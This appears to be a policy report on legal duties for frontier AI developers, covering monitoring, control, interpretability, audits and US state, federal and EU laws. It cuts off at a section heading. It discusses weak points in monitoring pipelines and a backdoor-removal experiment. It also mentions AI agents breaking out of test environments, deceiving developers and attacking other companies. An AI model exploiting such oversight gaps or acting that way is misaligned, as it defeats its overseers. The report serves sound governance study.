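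The law should also require developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. The assessment could begin by listing the models in use, what they can access and which safeguards the company has removed for its staff. Anthropic proposes a public risk report, published at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than those offered to customers. An independent evaluator would read an unredacted version and publish a review. This would reveal more than SB 53's confidential summaries do, but the developer would still decide which internal models count as substantially riskier.

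Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Such a rule would cover the right cases but rely on companies to describe their own systems honestly. A limit on the total computing a company may use to run a model before assessing it would be easier to verify, although it might not match the risk well. A statute could use both and require auditable records of every modification, so that an inspector could reconstruct what changed between reports.

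Evidence that the safeguards work is probably the most useful thing the law could require. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI found that neither company publishes enough for outsiders to judge the results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

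A company can report a high detection rate and still fail to act on many attacks. Suppose it monitors 90% of its agents' activity, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks there, 80% of the flagged attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but it would act on only about 52% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. The synthetic attacks must also resemble real ones, which is hard to verify. A regulator could let an independent evaluator write some of them and keep the attacks and the list of misses confidential, since a public list would show where the monitoring is weak.

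Other safeguards are easier to demonstrate. A company can run a timed drill to show that it can shut down its agents, and an auditor can test permissions by trying to open restricted files from an agent's account.

A statute that names a specific control technique would be much harder to get right. UK AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. A technique's value also depends on its setting. Human approval may work well for 50 deletions a day but become a formality at 10,000, and a monitor that catches one model's mistakes may miss those of its successor. If the law prescribed a technique that later stopped working, companies would have to keep paying for it and could cite it in court as proof that they had taken care. Legislators can avoid much of this by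 specifying what a control must achieve, for example that agents cannot alter the record of their own actions. That requirement would still make sense if every current monitoring method became obsolete.

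## The forms a legal duty can take

A legislature that wants developers to examine what happens inside their models could require a one-paragraph disclosure or forbid the release of any model that officials have not approved. These laws would have very different effects, because the form of a duty determines what an inspector can check and what the state can punish.

### Six duties, from light to heavy

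**Disclosure** requires a company to report what it does. A company that does very little still complies if it says so. Ball and Ramakrishnan place transparency among their lighter options. They suggest companies could report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so nobody has to define what counts as a new model.

**Following one's own framework** is the core of SB 53, which holds large developers to plans they write themselves.

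**An outside audit** requires the company to open its records or models to someone who can dispute its claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a narrower version in which companies would hire independent safety auditors only for particularly risky decisions.

**A performance standard** specifies a result that developers must achieve. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard under which a generative AI model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers compile the question banks themselves, with at least 500 questions of each kind, so they have some control over how hard the test is.

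The law can require developers to use a **named technique**. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training.

**Approval before release** reverses the burden of proof. The company has to satisfy officials before it can sell anything, whereas under the other duties the state usually has to show that a company broke a rule. Nuclear regulation, at the strict end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, combines operating licences for each site with continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

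The order is approximate, since a requirement to run one cheap test binds a company less than an audit by someone with full access. Except for a rule that names a technique, these duties can also be method-neutral, meaning the law sets the result or the question to be answered and lets the developer choose the technique.

### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes what the company does, and a performance-based rule prescribes the results. A management-based rule requires the company to plan by identifying its own hazards, choosing its own precautions and checking whether they work.

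Meat inspection shows why a government might choose the last of these. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to list their hazards, find the points in the process where they could control each one, set their own limit for each point and record what they did when they exceeded a limit. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

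Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule mainly on whether the government can measure the outcome at reasonable cost. If it can, a performance standard is usually best, because companies will look for the cheapest way to meet it. Technology-based rules can work if companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. The case for management-based rules is strongest when the outcome is too costly to measure and companies differ or their technology is changing. Even then, these rules work only if the regulator can get companies to plan for the public's goals and carry out the plans.

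Frontier developers are few and train their models in broadly similar ways, but their technology is still changing quickly. A law passed in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders, then the most prominent interpretability method. Within a year, Google DeepMind had published negative results for them.

A regulator can measure the outcome of some control measures, such as restricted permissions and shutdown procedures. It can use evaluations to confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but rarely to confirm that it lacks one. Interpretability has no accepted measure of whether a search of a model's internals found what was there. Coglianese and Lazer's framework therefore supports performance standards for some control measures and management-based duties for most of the rest.

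In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) also favour management-based rules for AI, because foundation models have too many uses for a uniform test to cover. They would allow narrow prescriptive rules where a risk is well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states that required prevention planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules, as evidence that management-based rules can work.

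Those results are encouraging, but they concern harms that happen often enough to count. Nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI developer's plan prevented, so a planning requirement could be useless for years before anyone noticed.

A legislature also has to decide whether companies must carry out their plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to follow it. The theory is that a company forced to look for improvements will find some that pay for themselves. This approach could work for better logging of AI agents, which also helps engineers find bugs, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to delay a profitable release.

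Enforcing the plan, as SB 53 does, gives developers an incentive to promise little. For example, a developer that monitors about 90% of its agents' activity would risk a fine if it promised 95% in its plan, but would comply without changing anything if it promised 80%. Setting minimum contents for the plan, or giving a regulator the power to reject weak ones, would reduce this incentive.

### How specific the law should be

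Schuett and colleagues described legal requirements as ranging in specificity from high-level principles to detailed rules. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear exactly what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and add rules as knowledge improves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommended principles-based duties for the UK.

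Schuett and colleagues base their advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that safety practices are immature, and that companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public's. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

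The last assumption is the most questionable. An official needs to know a lot about interpretability to decide whether a company searched a model's internals adequately, even though judging finished work takes less foresight than writing a rule for work nobody has done yet. Without officials who have that knowledge, almost any plausible document could satisfy a principle. A legislature that chooses principles because its regulator is weak may therefore have chosen the approach that most needs a strong regulator.

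### Supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving officials the power to obtain a company's private information and discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors already work this way. They read internal documents, interview staff, assess new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

For AI, the law would forbid some activity, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would start by reviewing regular reports from the developer, ask for more information when something concerned them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good practice from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

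Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only when no other approach can achieve their aims, when those aims matter more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and when supervision could succeed. It might fail because AI companies can pay staff far more than governments can, and because supervisors may become too deferential to the people they oversee. Officials may also act arbitrarily, companies may not know what will satisfy them, and the supervisor's files would attract hackers. Wills considers these problems serious but manageable.

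Supervision has its clearest advantage over disclosure in internal deployment. A disclosure law has to define in advance which unreleased models a company must report, and California's use of the word "extensively" shows how hard that is. A supervisor can ask what models the company's staff are using this month and follow up if the answer is alarming. A legislature could limit abuse of this power by requiring written reasons for any order and allowing a quick appeal.

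### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to write good AI rules, and that industry-written standards leave public choices to people voters cannot hold accountable. The government would set the required outcome, and private regulators would compete to develop ways of achieving it.

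Their main example for frontier models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find weaknesses. An expert group would grant licences to companies whose work justified high confidence that a model could not help non-state actors make such weapons, even under the best known attacks. The group would refine that principle over time, perhaps into numerical measures. It could suspend or revoke the licence of a company whose methods failed.

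In theory, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because they would all have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. This works if the government can tell whether they have achieved it. Officials can compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but for pathogens they would have to rely on expert judgement and on evidence like the novice trial, which was inconclusive. A lenient regulator could keep its licence for years because attacks are rare. The scheme would have the advantage of paying more people to work on this measurement problem, but the government would need a solution before it could police the market.

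Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between private regulators could fail if there are too few companies to regulate. With eight frontier developers and four regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its income. Licensing regulators in several countries could enlarge the market and spare developers from repeating similar tests for each government.

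Some proposals include licensed verifiers but don't require companies to use them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a version in which AI companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. That would reward careful companies, but a company that expected to fail could stay out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license competing verifiers, according to a Fathom statement carried by Webull.

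### One duty in six forms

If a legislature wanted developers to look inside a coding agent for signs that it will misuse passwords or deceive its overseers, it could draft the duty in any of these forms.

| Form | Draft duty | What an inspector could check | How a developer could comply without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how you examined the model's internals and what you found | Whether the statement matches internal records | Truthfully report a brief search, or none |
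| Own framework | Write a plan for examining the internals, and follow it | Whether staff completed each step | Plan a token search |
| Outside audit | Give an independent evaluator access to weights and activations, and publish the conclusions | The evaluator's qualifications, time and access | Choose an undemanding evaluator, then ignore the findings |
| Performance standard | Show that your methods find 95% of planted flaws, with few false alarms | The score on secret test models | Tune the methods to the kinds of flaws that testers usually plant |
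| Named technique | Train a sparse autoencoder on the model and review its features for signs of deception | Whether the autoencoder and the review exist | File the results and change nothing |
| Approval | Do not release the model until the agency accepts your examination of its internals | Everything submitted, and whatever else the agency demands | Submit a file too complex for the agency to assess, or use the model only internally |

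An inspector could most easily enforce a duty to disclose or a duty to use a named technique, since both mainly involve checking that something exists. But a company could satisfy either one without learning anything about its agent. A performance standard comes closest to testing whether the company's methods work, but the test models it needs do not exist yet. An approval requirement has the same weakness, because the agency would have no reliable way to tell an adequate examination from an inadequate one.

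For now, requiring disclosure combined with an outside audit looks like the best approach for interpretability. The developer's published account would give the auditor specific statements to check. If the account said the developer had never studied how its agent behaves when it encounters a password, a supervisor could also require that study.

A control duty, by contrast, could require that agents be unable to alter their own logs. An inspector could test this by trying to alter the logs from an agent's account, and a company would find it hard to pass a thorough version of that test without becoming somewhat safer.

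### Promoting the tools without requiring them

Governments can also pay for better tools. FAS recommends that the United States fund interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. It also proposes research agreements in which government experts look for national security weaknesses in a model and interpretability researchers try to fix them. Funding can help a field that is too immature for a mandate, but it does not require companies to use the results.

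Procurement puts some commercial pressure on developers. FAS proposes that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work and, when comparing bids, count it against a system if its workings are poorly understood. Agencies would then need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which FAS concedes is currently difficult. They could more easily set conditions they can check, such as complete logs and limited permissions for AI agents.

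*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes using markets to price and reduce AI risk, and insurance is one way to do this. An insurer that covered damage caused by AI agents would have a reason to charge developers less if they had tested their monitors. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Environmental Protection Agency experimented with using insurers' engineers to check whether chemical plants complied with its risk management rules. Catastrophic AI risk is harder to insure because insurers have no past claims from which to estimate a price. Schuett and colleagues also note that the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. A company has little reason to buy cover for losses that would bankrupt it anyway.

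Legally protecting outside researchers would be cheaper. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who looks for flaws may lose access or face a lawsuit. A legislature could stop companies from penalising people who test in good faith, report problems privately and do not spread dangerous output. This would help with evaluation, but much less with interpretability or control, because researchers would still have only a customer's access.

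*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. All four authors work at Martian, an AI company. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the larger model, and the developer would train it on the same data and to imitate that model. Anyone could then study the analog's internals. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the direct cost at about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion parameters. Regulators could fine developers that failed to comply or temporarily suspend their future releases.

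The proposal depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a change to the model's activations that disabled the backdoor. When they translated that change for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another experiment transferred similar changes from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These are good results, but the largest increase in size was eightfold, and the proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the models they represent.

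Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models. A small analog of GPT-6.2 Astra would probably not be able to break into Zero Energy, so studying it might reveal little about how the full model decides to attack a network. Analogs therefore seem more useful for developing interpretability methods than for checking claims about a particular model. They would also carry some risk, since a developer cannot recall published weights if someone later finds dangerous knowledge in them. The duty would begin with a release, so the public would get no analog of a model that a company used only internally.

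## What current laws and bills require

American states' frontier AI laws require the two lightest of those six duties, disclosure and following the developer's own framework, and Illinois also requires an outside audit. The European Union also requires evaluation directly. Most of the bills proposed in the second half of 2026 are heavier and would let officials stop a model.

The table compares the main laws and bills as of early December 2026. The three federal bills are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. AB 1 is a California bill that would strengthen SB 53. A dash means published accounts of a bill do not mention that duty.

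| Instrument and status | Coverage | Evaluation | Interpretability | Control | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Models trained with at least 10^25 operations | Required, including adversarial testing | Not required; evaluators' access may include activations | Security must guard against a model copying itself out | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the European AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
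| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations; stricter tier above $500 million in revenue | As the developer's framework provides | Not required | Framework must cover models that evade oversight | The developer; the state enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California | As the framework provides, in more detail | Not required | Similar to California | The developer; the state enforces | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
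| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Similar to California | As the framework provides | Not required | Framework must describe mitigations | An independent auditor, yearly | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Over 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Framework, plus a verifier's own methods for the largest developers | Not required | Verifier judges monitoring and mitigation, including for internal use | A yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
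| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Required | – | – | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Required | – | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block models; liability to third parties |
| California AB 1 (bill, introduced 7 December 2026) | Over 10^25 operations; stricter tier above $100 million a year in research spending | Before internal use and before release | – | – | State-assigned evaluators inside companies | Emergency orders, including suspension |

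### Catastrophic risks and safety incidents

The state laws address very large harms. In California and Illinois, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of the model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Levi and colleagues put New York's casualty threshold at 100 people, although Kodama and Chen describe New York's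 RAISE Act as quite similar to California's SB 53 apart from its faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks.

Small differences in wording could decide whether a developer has to assess a risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but counts any help with a weapon, expert-level or not, if that help "is not publicly available". If a model explains a laboratory step that any competent graduate student knows but no website describes, that might count under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The meaning of "single incident" could also be disputed. If an agent stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, the total loss would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

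The EU's Code of Practice starts from a list of four risks. Three of them (weapons, cyber offence and loss of control) resemble those in the American state laws. The fourth, harmful manipulation, does not appear in the state laws.

Laws also have to define the incidents that developers must report. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit these categories well. An attack that injures nobody falls outside the first and third, and would fall within the second only if it did enormous damage. The fourth would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just Hugging Face.

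*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) states that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control therefore comes from companies that chose to report them. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would explicitly cover such incidents and give developers 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

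The FRONTIER Act's July text would count any loss of control and any theft of weights, even if nobody was harmed, but it does not define loss of control. If agents broke out of a test environment to find out how their work would be graded, a developer could argue that they were still working on their assigned task. A definition based on whether an agent had exceeded its authorised access would be easier to apply, because the developer's permission records would usually show whether it had.

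Reporting deadlines also vary. California allows 15 days for most incidents, while New York, Illinois and the federal bill allow 72 hours. The EU's Code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. Early reports are useful for containing an attack, but a company rarely understands within three days why its agents did something, so regulators may learn more from the later reports.

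### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. No other law in force comes as close to naming a technique, but "adversarial testing" is broad enough to cover both a few employees trying jailbreaks for a week and a security firm attacking the model for three months.

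The Code of Practice gives examples of evaluation methods, from benchmarks and red-teaming to trials with human participants, and leaves the choice to the developer. It is stricter about what evaluators should have: enough computing power, staff and engineering support, and documentation that may include the training data and earlier test results.

The Code addresses interpretability only through its provision for adequate access to the model. Kodama and Chen report that this access "may include" activations, logits, the model's chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards, as far as this is appropriate for assessing the risk and compatible with the model's security. An evaluator who wanted to run probes could cite the Code when asking for activations, but a developer could also cite it when refusing on security grounds. An evaluator who gets the activations has no duty to analyse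 them.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

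The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. For a developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A fine that large might affect a decision about a major release, while California's hardly would.

Signatories had to start following the Code in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. Four months is too short to judge enforcement. An important test will be whether the AI Office challenges developers' own views of which methods and what access are "appropriate", since much of the Code depends on that word.

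### California, New York and Illinois

AEI describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a large developer's safety framework to explain, among other things, how the developer approaches national and international standards and industry best practices. This would include standards for new methods. If the US standards agency published a standard for examining a model's internals, a large developer would have to explain how it approached that standard, though it could presumably explain that it had decided not to use it.

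The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analyzes a 2025 draft of the California bill that would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The draft delayed the audits to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require audits, and requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

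California has since begun to build a supply of auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Together with a companion law, it creates a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor.

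California has responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly in court. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had not adequately secured and monitored its models during testing. According to White, his office is separately monitoring compliance with SB 53, which was meant to give the state earlier warning than a lawsuit can. A lawsuit can produce damaging evidence and large penalties, but it comes after the harm and may take years.

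New York's RAISE Act will add little to what California's SB 53 already requires. It may mainly speed up incident reporting across the country, because a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by taking the 15 days California allows.

Illinois made a bigger change with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year who has technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor's report must describe each deviation and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

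The Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit also checks whether they do. But the auditor does not have to judge whether a framework is adequate. A developer that promised only a superficial search of its model's activations, and carried it out, would pass. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The first few audits may set those standards by example.

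Illinois's requirement to write a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so auditors will have no earlier Illinois framework to check. They could use the frameworks developers already publish for California, and a sensible developer would write one document that satisfies all three states.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The July text contains the most detailed American scheme for outside checking.

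It would sort developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new model. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both thresholds to move up a tier, so one that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

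The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Given Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models, the rule against lowering thresholds looks like a mistake that Congress should correct.

Large developers would write a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it, much as in Illinois. The auditor would get access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

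Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge both whether the company had kept its promises and whether its framework, monitoring and mitigation were adequate. It would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held.

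The bill lets the verifiers choose their methods. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies, and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete. This is a good way to avoid writing a particular technique into statute. It also gives the hardest technical decision to the Under Secretary's office, which would have to recognise a weak plan before it caused problems.

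The standard that verifiers would apply is more questionable. Under it, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and estimates a 5% chance that it contributes to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The standard therefore allows more danger from more valuable models. It also requires a probability that no evaluation can currently provide, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

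A developer that refused to hire a verifier, withheld access or failed to file its reports could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the verification section sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the developer does too little, its main penalty is an unfavourable report, which it must publish with redactions.

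The bill has a stronger remedy for emergencies. If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the model's development, release or internal use suspended or restricted. The Secretary's order could also let the model keep running under stated safeguards, so the government could require a specific control measure without banning it.

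Under the July text, the first regular report might arrive more than two years after the law passed. If Congress enacted the text with effect from 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to issue the licensing rules. If the first verifier then received its licence at the end of March 2028, the largest developers would have until the end of March 2029 to hire a verifier. The first regular report might follow six months later.

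Trahan has since published a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three serious federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The July text already contained versions of those features. The clearest change seems to be the bill's treatment of state laws. Its July sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

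### The other federal bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The regulator would need a rule for inconclusive tests like the novice trial, or it would have to decide case by case whether to block or approve a model on weak evidence.

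The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. The liability provision might do as much for control as a technical rule would. If a developer had to pay for the damage when its agent broke into another company's servers, it would have a financial reason to restrict the agent's permissions, and it could choose how to do so.

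None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, could undo much of what the states have done. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed, the first Illinois audits might never take place, and much would then depend on how strong its federal rules were.

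### California's December bills

California legislators introduced two major frontier AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Serious work on them begins in January, so both may change considerably.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations, which would probably bring in many of the efficient models that SB 53 misses. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the bill as "SB 53 gets embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The strongest duties would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This spending test is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

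The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. Developers could no longer argue about whether internal use was "extensive". The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

For large developers, the state would assign evaluators to work inside the company. The developer could not pick an undemanding evaluator, as it can in an ordinary audit. Embedded evaluators could also notice changes to a model between formal assessments, but they would need access to the models and logs to do so. The California Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a model.

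Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how developers use their computing power. Developers would publish monthly reports on how much they devote to risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share for risk mitigation. Developers could presumably count interpretability research towards that share, so the bill might lead them to do a good deal of it without requiring any particular result.

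Bonta's office is sponsoring both bills. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, provided legislators fix its technical problems, and expects it to pass in similar form. He calls SB 27 much more aggressive and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago. Another December bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

### How the texts treat the three families of tools

Legislators consistently require evaluation, but not interpretability or control tools. The legal force of the evaluation requirement varies a great deal. The American state laws require developers to assess their models but let them choose the thresholds and methods. The EU requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing but sets no pass mark. The MONITOR Act would attach the greatest consequence to the results, since a model's release would depend on them.

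The laws mostly require developers to describe their control measures or report when those measures fail. California came closer to requiring a specific control with SB 1047, which would have made developers keep the technical ability to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had that ability. This caution is hard to justify on technical grounds, because shutdown procedures and permissions are among the easiest safeguards to test. None of the three state laws requires such tests, so the gap between what the law requires and what regulators could already check is widest for control.

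No law in force requires interpretability by name. The FRONTIER Act's rules on frameworks, audits and verifiers do not either, and Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 does not mention it. The EU's clause on activations comes closest, but it concerns access.

Interpretability could still become a legal requirement in practice through the FRONTIER Act's licensing system. If a verifier's approved plan relied on probes, a developer would find it hard to argue that access to activations was not "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Once the methods were good enough, the Under Secretary could also refuse to license plans that did not examine a model's internals. Congress would not have to amend the law, but at least one verifier would have to risk its licence by relying on the method.

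## Voluntary assurance and industry self-regulation

Leading developers already test their models, publish risk reports and let outsiders examine their work in ways that no law requires. This is self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules or accept someone else's. A company that openly drops these rules usually breaks no law, though it can still face legal penalties for lying to customers or investors about its practices.

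A company can regulate itself by adopting a policy that it can later rewrite. Companies can also form an industry body to share methods and agree on good practice, or make promises to a government, which are more embarrassing to abandon. A company can also give an outside evaluator access and let it publish its findings, which is the only one of these options that necessarily produces evidence from someone other than the company.

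### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

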